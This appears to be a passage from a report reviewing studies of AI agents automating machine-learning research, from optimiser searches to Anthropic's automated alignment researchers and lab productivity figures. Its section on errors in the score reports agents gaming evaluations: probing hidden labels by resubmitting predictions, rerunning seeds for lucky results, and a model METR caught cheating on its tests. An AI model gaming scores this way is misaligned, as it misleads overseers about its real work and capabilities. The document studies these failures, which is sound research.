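The score on the familiar tasks rose at every stage, while the score on new tasks was highest after the first generation. The early notes gave general advice, such as letting the learning rate fall to zero. Later notes increasingly recorded recipes for the three tasks in the search. The critics would expect this pattern, but the decline on new tasks is not firm evidence. Each task had only three runs, and accuracy on one of the new tasks varied by more than a percentage point between runs, enough to move the average by about as much as the differences in the new-task column.

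The last row shows a much clearer result. The code that the agents had accumulated did well on the familiar tasks even without an agent, but did badly on the new ones. On an image task, it reached 35% accuracy, compared with 56% for the original recipe. An agent with access to the same code reached about 62%, because it could check whether the code suited the network and change it. Fixed recipes from such a search can therefore do poorly outside the setting they were developed in, while an agent that adapts them can still do well.

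Unlike OPAL on Amharic, these agents gained far more than a learning-rate sweep did. On the small language model, the original learning rate was the best of the five that Lu and colleagues tried, but the agent without notes still reduced the loss from 4.480 to 4.332. It could draw on known methods that the original recipe did not use. Across all models and tasks, 35% of the runs without notes and 79% of the runs with notes ended with Muon or something similar.

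Some agents did worse than the original training recipe. Without notes, GPT-5.5 raised the error of a network that solves a physics equation from 0.041 to 0.141, and with notes the error was still 0.085. It also did slightly worse than the original recipe on an older type of language model, with or without notes. The notes raised the average score across the six new tasks from −0.36 to +3.11 for GPT-5.5 and from +0.80 to +4.30 for GPT-6.1, but lowered it slightly for Opus 5.5, from +5.22 to +4.87. Opus had written the notes and was already doing well on those tasks without them.

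Every task in the study fits on a single chip, so the new tasks test transfer to other problems but not to larger models. With small models, it is feasible to give an agent one chance to adapt each recipe, because a bad edit wastes only a few hours of computation. A team training a leading model would have to trust the agent with a run that takes months, or return to proxy tasks.

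## Why agents succeed or fail when given a score

When a language model improves a program, it may have recalled a solution from its training data, learned something from its experiments, or made so many attempts that one happened to work. The searches for better training methods don't distinguish between these explanations. An agent that mostly recalls solutions will do well where people have published something close to the answer and badly elsewhere, so the explanation affects how far we can assume that agents will find efficient optimisation algorithms for unfamiliar problems.

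### Recall and search

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to find the lowest values of hidden mathematical functions, without the clues that would let a model recall an answer. The models had 50 tries at each function and saw only the range of each variable and the values at the points they had already tried. The researchers set the same problems to CMA-ES, a standard search method that starts with no knowledge of the problem. CMA-ES draws random guesses from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the regions where guesses scored well.

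The table gives averages over the three models. Coverage is the share of the permitted range that a search explored.

| Hidden functions | Language model's wins | CMA-ES's wins | Language model's coverage | CMA-ES's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, two variables | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems, two variables | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| Standard test set, two variables | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
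| Standard test set, five variables | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

Redko and colleagues conclude that language models are worse at optimisation than classic methods, but their results are mixed. The models clearly beat the classic methods on the random formulas, which have many low points, so almost any downhill path ends somewhere good. They did worse than the classic methods when the lowest point was isolated or there were more variables. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model ten random points and asked for the next guess. The guess was always close to the best of the ten, even when the model was told to act like a Bayesian optimiser, a method designed to try regions that have been little explored.

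The researchers' explanation is that CMA-ES adjusts its settings after each result, while a language model's weights stay fixed during the search. New results only add text to the model's input, which it processes using what it learned in training.

The next experiment used a practical task, writing kernels, which are small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics chip. An agent wrote a kernel in either CUDA, a common language, or TVM IR, a much rarer one, then revised it using error messages or timings over up to five rounds. On the harder of two sets of 100 kernels, which had unusually small inputs, the model gpt-oss-120b's share of correct kernels rose from 33% in the first round to 44% in the fifth in CUDA, but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. The other models mostly followed the same pattern, so feedback seemed to help in the familiar language and do harm in the unfamiliar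 one.

In TVM IR the agent started with a correct program and had to speed it up, while in CUDA it had to translate a program from another language. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot attribute the difference to familiarity alone. The fall is also less serious than it looks, because an agent can keep its best earlier version when a revision breaks something.

Comparing input sizes gives better evidence, because the language stays the same. On standard sizes in TVM IR, the agent did about as well as MetaSchedule, a conventional search program that learns from its timings which changes are promising. On unusually small inputs, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65–71% of cases. When asked for CUDA kernels, models reused the same few settings even though the prompt stated the input size. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels.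 Kernels with these reused settings were up to 1.76 times slower than kernels with the best settings for their size.

Redko and colleagues also compared step-by-step revision with a method that made five independent attempts, then a sixth after seeing the results of all five. Revision improved more kernels for a similar budget, except for CUDA at standard sizes, where the two methods performed about equally. So feedback provides a benefit that extra attempts alone don't, at least when the first attempt leaves room for improvement.

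*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on eight tasks that models know more about, such as finding a short route through 60 cities, writing prompts and packing items into bins. Every model started from the same candidates and produced ten new ones in each of 30 generations by revising some of the best so far. The researchers also measured each model's unaided ability by taking the best of twelve direct attempts at the task.

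Models with nearly equal unaided ability often reached very different final results. The rate at which a model's search beat its previous best explained about twice as much of the variation in these results as unaided ability did. This is close to circular, since a search that keeps beating its previous best will usually end with a good result. In a finer analysis, unaided ability and the size of each revision explained 20% of the variation. Adding how often a revision beat the candidate it came from raised this to 37%, but this analysis has the same weakness.

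An experiment in the same study is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took a model that was good at revising candidates and replaced a growing share of its proposals with those of another model, which had similar unaided ability but was worse at revising. As the share grew, results got steadily worse on the route and packing tasks, but the effect on prompt writing was weaker and less consistent. Improving an existing candidate therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from solving the problem directly. The most successful models made frequent small improvements close to their best candidates, and producing more novel candidates did not predict success. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and current ones may search differently.

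On Zhang and colleagues' tasks, models that searched close to their best candidate kept improving, while weaker models moved between very different candidates. In the other study, the same approach made models lose to CMA-ES on hidden functions with an isolated lowest point. This approach should therefore help with tuning a well-studied training method, where there is already a good candidate to refine, but finding a new kind of learning algorithm may require searching much further away.

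### A few edits and a hidden opponent

An agent with poor judgement can still score well if it makes enough attempts. *OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026) gave twelve language models a program that plays a game (Breakthrough, Othello, Hex, Connect 4 or the number puzzle 2048) and asked them to improve it in no more than five edits. The models saw the results of test games and short records of play, but not the code of the opponent or reference program that determined the final score, so they could not write a program specifically to beat it.

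In half of the experiments, the starting program was deliberately weak. On new games, the edited program did better than this weak program in 21 of the 60 combinations of model and game, and 11 of those were in 2048. On Connect 4, nine of the twelve models ended at the same level as the weak program.

The other experiments started from a program with a decent algorithm. In 47 of these 60 cases, the selected program was the unedited original. It was a real improvement in eight cases and a harmful edit in five. At first sight, this suggests that agents can repair poor algorithms but rarely improve decent ones.

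However, the set-up made improvement hard to detect. On Othello and Hex, the win rate against the hidden opponent did not change for any model, so in 24 of the 60 cases the score could not reflect partial progress. The quick tests during editing also used only three games each. Suppose an edit raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the old and new versions each play three games, the new one wins more games in only 44% of comparisons and fewer in 25%. An agent relying on these tests will often discard good edits.

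Peng and Wang also tried ten and fifteen edits, and the typical result did not improve. More attempts therefore don't always help, but fifteen is still very few. Prime Intellect's best agent in the speedrun, which was given a far more precise score, was still making progress after the first day.

Peng and Wang also looked for signs of recall. With the weak starting programs, the selected version contained a well-known algorithm in 24 of 60 cases. They then disguised the games by changing their names and the names in the code, but not the rules. If the models had depended on recognising the games, their results should have fallen. Instead, they rose slightly, by 0.043 on average, on a scale where the weakest model averaged 0.31 and the strongest 0.67. The difference could easily be chance. The test rules out reliance on names much better than it rules out reliance on known algorithms, because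 a model can recall that looking several moves ahead works well in two-player games without knowing that it is playing Othello.

### Reproducing improvements that people had made

An agent may fail to improve a training method because it lacks the idea or because it cannot turn the idea into working code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by giving agents the idea. It used the main track of the NanoGPT speedrun, which ranks entries by training time. People had cut that time from 45 minutes to under three minutes in about a year.

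The benchmark has 19 tasks, one for each of 19 records. The agent receives the code of the previous record and tries to match the speed of the next. It works either without help or with a hint, which can be pseudocode, a description in words or a miniature paper. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it to 9.5, the agent scores 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

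Zhao and colleagues found that agents running on DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints, so in 2025 implementation was itself an obstacle. An agent that cannot implement a good idea may also conclude from its failed experiment that the idea is bad.

That result no longer describes what agents can do. Within a year, newer agents beat a human record on another track of the same contest. However, they did not repeat the 2025 test, and their track excludes the new network designs and chip-specific code that the 19 records include.

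### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has run two studies of automated research on problems that take more than a few edits. The first was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's unreliable labels. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak model stands in for people, because Anthropic wants to know what people can do once models become smarter than they are. (Jiaxin Wen and Chen Yueh-Han, each listed first on one of the two studies, are not the Wen and Chen who studied optimisers.)

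Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher gets 60% right and the student would get 80% right with correct labels, a new method that gets the student to 75% scores (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

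Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and worked far more hours.

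Most of the agents' methods combined familiar ingredients, but some surprised the researchers, who had expected several of these approaches to fail. One of the surprising methods rated each training example by how well its label fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, for instance by checking whether similar examples had the same label. It then trained on only the higher-rated half and scored 0.75.

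The agents improved faster and finished with higher scores when people started each one with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. In the team's preliminary tests, giving the agents specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance worked much worse, because many plausible ideas turned out to be useless and the agents wasted effort on them.

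The final score came from data that the agents had not trained on, some of it from different collections of chat replies. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect optimising against the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on entirely different tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code, allowing only changes to settings. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much worse on code.

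The team also tried one of the stronger methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. The method needed the model to have clear initial preferences between replies, and on the production data these were too weak. Wen and colleagues had tried only one way of asking the model for its preferences, and suspect that a better one would have helped. This was a single attempt, so the other methods may still work on a leading model, but the team has not shown that any of them does.

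### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test with stronger safeguards. The test covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.

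The score combined three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another.

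For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers then tried one leading method for each behaviour on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size, and the gains held. They also held in almost every comparison when another AI system questioned the models in simulated conversations. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the results did not generalise.

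This is the best evidence of transfer in the experiments described so far, although the larger models were still far smaller than leading ones. All ten reported methods did worse than the original model on a test of following instructions, and five lost between 9.5 and 12 points, but this hardly affected the score. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general ability, but it could detect only losses of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points or more on each test.

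For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 training methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

However, the people could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods. For three of the seven behaviours, no human proposal both passed the ability check and scored above zero, and a few trial runs might have fixed some of those proposals. The result is strong evidence that testing many ideas beats submitting one untested idea, but weak evidence that the agents had better ideas.

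Another comparison better isolates the value of the ideas. The researchers started 30 searches from the human proposals and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction, and both groups reached similar scores. Assigned directions helped in the weak-to-strong study, but the two results may not conflict, because those directions were loose and differed between agents, while each of the 30 human-guided searches began from one specific idea. The agents in the later study also started with a survey of published methods and relied on it heavily. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing agreement with mistaken beliefs used variants of one published approach.

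The usual approach isn't always best. In two extra searches, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that another model rated too predictable. For power-seeking behaviour, the resulting method did much better than the ordinary one in the simulated conversations, but for agreement with mistaken beliefs it did worse.

### How a search finds errors in the score

Suppose an agent has to speed up a program that sorts lists. The score is the running time, and the scorer checks only that the output is in order. A weak search that adjusts a few settings may make the program 10% faster. A stronger search, which can write any program, may find one that always returns an empty list. An empty list counts as being in order, so this program passes the check, finishes almost instantly and beats every real sorting algorithm. If somebody fixes the check, the next winner may be a program that stores the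 answers to the test lists.

Agents can fail when given a score because the score measures real quality plus some error. Real gains have a limit and usually need a good idea, while an error in the score can be large and easy to exploit. A stronger search is more likely to find such errors, and because it keeps the highest-scoring candidate, a single large error is enough to outscore all the real improvements.

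Chance also causes errors. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and each test uses 200 new questions, its scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. An agent that tests this unchanged model 100 times and reports the best result will typically report about 78%. A real improvement of three points would be hard to distinguish from chance when chance alone can produce an apparent gain of eight.

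Anthropic's agents did much of this in practice. In the weak-to-strong study, they found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so they could judge answers without using the teacher. On the coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They repeatedly changed the random starting point of training and kept the luckiest result. They worked out hidden labels by resubmitting their predictions with one answer changed and checking whether the score rose or fell. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Some tricks passed the out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ from the training data, because the new data had the same flaws.

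Chen and colleagues had their agents submit trained models instead of predictions and had another model inspect the code before each run. Afterwards they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model to try to get a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the reported methods came from a confirmed case of cheating. The inspector was also a Claude model, so it may have missed subtler cases, but cheating was rare enough that the search was still useful.

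Sometimes a program exploits a weakness in the score without anyone intending it. In OptiArena, five models produced Connect 4 programs that won more games than the weak starting program. But when checked against a complete solution of the game, three of the five played no more optimal moves than the starting program, and one of those three played fewer. Peng and Wang suggest that such programs may have exploited an opponent that looked only a limited number of moves ahead.

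The same problem can make it hard to tell how capable an AI system is. METR (2026), which evaluates leading models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

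| How METR counts attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the largest figure is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows, so the more than twentyfold difference comes entirely from what was counted as success. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the way people set the tasks may be part of the problem.

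### When a score is enough

The assumption is most plausible when testing a candidate takes little computation, because agents can then correct their bad guesses. Chen and colleagues' agents could test hundreds of methods because each training run took half an hour. But the score must also be accurate enough to distinguish a small improvement from luck, and OptiArena's scores, which came from three-game tests, were not. Repeating a test reduces the random error but leaves less computation for the search. Halving the error takes about four times as many test games or questions.

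Known structure helps because a model can start near a good answer and improve it with small changes. When the model knows little about a problem, it can use another search method. Redko and colleagues tested Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES proposes points and the language model can override them. It beat the language model alone on 67 of 100 physical functions and 38 of 48 five-variable ones. An automated researcher could write and run such a hybrid itself, so a language model's tendency to search close to its best candidate need not limit the whole system. The hybrid still needs many evaluations, which would take too much compute if each one were a full training run.

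Tests are harder to game when they are varied and partly hidden, and when someone checks the winning method on a new problem. Results generalised when several benchmarks measured the same behaviour, but not when only one did. However, varied tests help only if they have different flaws, as the tricks that passed the out-of-distribution tests show.

Chen and colleagues also tried a case close to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This suggests that a good automated score can replace a lot of human work even on a leading model. However, the 65% comes from the same audit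 the agent was optimising, so the result needs confirmation on a separate test.

Building a score that agents can safely optimise takes considerable research. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark they considered in the main study before deciding whether to use it. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, agents can take over much of the search for better methods before they can take over the rest of the research, including the design of evaluations.

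## What laboratories report, and where past gains came from

AI companies already use automated search on systems they run every day. A company keeps a change only if it works at full scale, so these results are a better test of transfer than a contest record. But the companies mostly measure and publish the results themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search in which language models write the changes to programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The system then changes, scores and selects programs, as earlier evolutionary searches did. When selecting, it also favours variety in features such as length, so that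 the pool doesn't fill with near-copies of one program.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists two results from inside Google. One search produced a simple formula for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the formula recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Another improved a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles. Using only measured running times, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tiles, which made the kernel 23% faster on average.

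Google DeepMind reported that the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving would mean that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. At Google's scale, a 1% saving is worth a lot of money. But a much better algorithm for the kernel made only a small difference to the larger objective of training Gemini with less time and computation.

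People also do a lot of work around each search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Starting from a simple script, the search found designs similar to MultiMax, which the researchers already knew. In a typical project, the researchers designed the environment, did a small run and worked out why results on held-out data lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising. They then did a larger run and fixed the new compute bottlenecks it created. They recommend such systems for problems that people can frame as optimising one or more numbers.

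### Choosing an optimiser for YouTube

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search on the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. Google wants the ranking to satisfy users in the long run, but long-term satisfaction takes days or weeks to measure, so the model trains on a stand-in objective that engineers build from signals such as watch time.

Two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro look for improvements. One proposes changes, trains each candidate for some hours and scores it on recorded data. The other picks the most promising candidates for tests on live users. Both read a shared journal of past results, so the first agent can learn which kinds of change score well on recorded data but fail with live users. People supply the initial idea and review the final measurements.

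One of the agents' successes was to replace the optimiser, Adagrad, with RMSprop. Both divide each gradient g by a measure of past gradients, but they keep that measure s differently:

Adagrad: s ← s + g²

RMSprop: s ← 0.95s + 0.05g²

In both cases the weight then moves by ηg/√s, where η is the learning rate (this leaves out momentum). Suppose the gradient always has size 1. With YouTube's old learning rate of 0.1, Adagrad's first step is 0.1 and its ten-thousandth is 0.001, because s keeps growing. RMSprop, with the new rate of 0.005, soon settles at steps of 0.005. Steps that don't keep shrinking may suit a model that has to keep up with new videos, though Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation. Switching from Adagrad to RMSprop raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06%, with an interval of 0.03% to 0.09%.

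RMSprop dates from 2012 and is available in every major machine-learning library, so the agent chose a known algorithm rather than discovering a new one. The engineers had left the old optimiser alone because tuning it took a lot of resources. The search was useful because it greatly reduced the resources needed to try alternatives, but its success isn't evidence that agents can find efficient algorithms that nobody has written down.

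In a separate result, the agents also cut training time eightfold, first by a factor of four and then by a factor of two, by adjusting the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the optimiser's settings. The live metrics did not get significantly worse. A gain that large from tuning shows that the old settings were far from good. The saving in computation may be smaller than the saving in time, because larger batches can shorten training by spreading the work over more chips.

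Most of the other successes were also close to published work. After hundreds of attempts, the agent arrived at a network design similar to gated linear units, a known component. On a different part of YouTube, the system chose FTRL, an established optimiser, and a "wide and deep" network, a design Google researchers had published ten years earlier. The network raised that part of YouTube's own metric by 1.10%, by far the largest gain in the paper. The best candidate for a new idea is a change to the stand-in objective. The agent analysed user logs and added a signal for whether someone was actively engaging with the site, and the new objective beat the one people had designed.

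On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' changes did better on average than 64% of the changes that people had launched in the previous six months. On the watch-page metric, they did better than 73%. The typical automated improvement was therefore somewhat better than the typical human one, but the bigger difference was in quantity, since the agents ran on the order of 100 experiments a week and people ran between one and ten.

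By default, the agents mostly made tiny changes, such as trying a learning rate of 0.11 after 0.1, so Wang and colleagues had to tell them to balance refinement with exploration and innovation. Agents with no record of earlier experiments proposed generic textbook improvements and got the worst results of any version tested.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same task before release. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

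Because the task stays the same, this is good evidence that the models have improved and that the latest ones do this kind of work far better than people do in a day. The absolute number means much less. A footnote says that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have spent years removing waste from the code that trains leading models, so that code presumably has no fiftyfold gain left.

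In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and it was not fully autonomous in any area.

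The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. So Claude judged its own contribution, and outsiders would need access to the records to check its ratings. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure speed, because Claude could lead many small tasks while people spent most of their time on a few hard ones.

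The figures from Anthropic look inconsistent until one compares what they count.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on the training-code task, April 2026 | about 52 times | one well-defined task with slack in the starting code |
| Code merged per engineer per day, mid-2026 against 2024 | 8 times | lines of code, whatever their value |
| Staff estimates of their own output with AI, March 2026 | 4 times | the median opinion of 130 research staff |
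| Work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | a share of research and development work |
| Pace of AI research, August 2026 | less than 2 times | the company's overall judgement |

Anthropic thinks that the lines of code overstate the productivity gain and that the staff estimates are somewhat too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of the company's February risk report, cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. The last row comes from the August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

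That row is the most relevant to how much automation has sped up AI research. It is also the least precise, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without Claude.

In early September 2026, OpenAI published an update on its own attempt to automate research, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can finish a well-defined task worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time while people direct it and set the priorities. The company made these measurements itself. Because OpenAI's definition leaves the choice of objectives to people, reaching the goal is little evidence for or against the sufficiency claim.

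### From a faster task to a faster laboratory

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how a fiftyfold gain on one task can go with less than a twofold gain overall. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose Claude makes half of a project 52 times as fast. The other half still takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/52), or 1.96. Making the first half infinitely fast would raise this only to 2. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took 26% of the time and Claude reduced that time to nothing, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. (Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the real figure should be higher.)

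At Anthropic, reviewing code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it, and employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when an experiment takes an hour of somebody's time instead of a week, researchers run experiments they would once have skipped. In one case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were a gain, but they did not save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

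Anthropic argues that progress would still accelerate a great deal even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because choosing them makes up only a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, if people kept 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. The company's own August estimate of the speedup is below 2 times. The gap could close as Claude improves, but it could also exist because the work that AI does not speed up, such as checking results and waiting for training runs, takes far more than 5% of the time.

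Claude's judgement about what to do next has improved on one narrow test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Using only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly favours the models. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

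### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Agents have done much of the work at these companies for only about a year. The longer record shows what people achieved before that and what kinds of change agents would have to find to continue the trend. Progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as less computation is needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If one year's methods need 3 × 10²² operations to reach some level and the next year's need 10²², efficiency has tripled.

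Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates, including two by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025), one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher of MIRI.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
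| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The median of Scher's separate estimates is a 16-fold gain per year. After three years of 3-fold annual gains, a laboratory needs a 27th of the original computation to match an old model, compared with about a 4,000th if the annual gains are 16-fold.

Estimates disagree partly because they use different methods. One approach picks a level of capability, finds the successive models that reached it with less computation, and fits a trend line to them. There are few such models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The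 other approach fits a statistical model to many systems at once, and its result depends on that model's assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the measured growth rate up to nine times too high.

The estimates also measure somewhat different things. Scher's approach tracks catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Catching up is easier than advancing, because a later developer can train on the output of a stronger model, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed to reproduce an old capability, but it does not help a laboratory train the first model at a new level.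 *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar objection to three estimates that all imply costs halve every six to eight months. Two are about training and the third is about running a finished model, so their agreement is largely a coincidence.

Based on this evidence, Epoch AI's review gives a guess that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. This rate is hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms seem to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. The two models differ in many details but share the same basic design.

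### A few changes whose benefit grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of these gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

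Most of the components made little difference. Better activation functions and ways of encoding word order helped slightly, and the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. The optimiser and the normalisation layers had larger effects, but each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate measurements together implied that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for language before 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a gap of nearly 300 times.

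Much of the missing gain appeared when Transformers and LSTMs were trained at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation, from 7.9 times at one level of error to 29 times at a lower level, which takes more computation to reach.

A little algebra shows why this happens. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove falls as aC⁻ᵖ for the old method and bC⁻ᑫ for the new one, where C is the computation used. Let f(C) be the new method's advantage, so that it needs only C/f(C) to match the old method at C. Setting the two errors equal gives

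f(C) = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. With illustrative values of 0.06 for p and 0.08 for q, the exponent is 0.25, and the advantage grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in computation. A small difference in slope can therefore become a large difference in efficiency at the scale of a leading model.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023. Gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting doublings.

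| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
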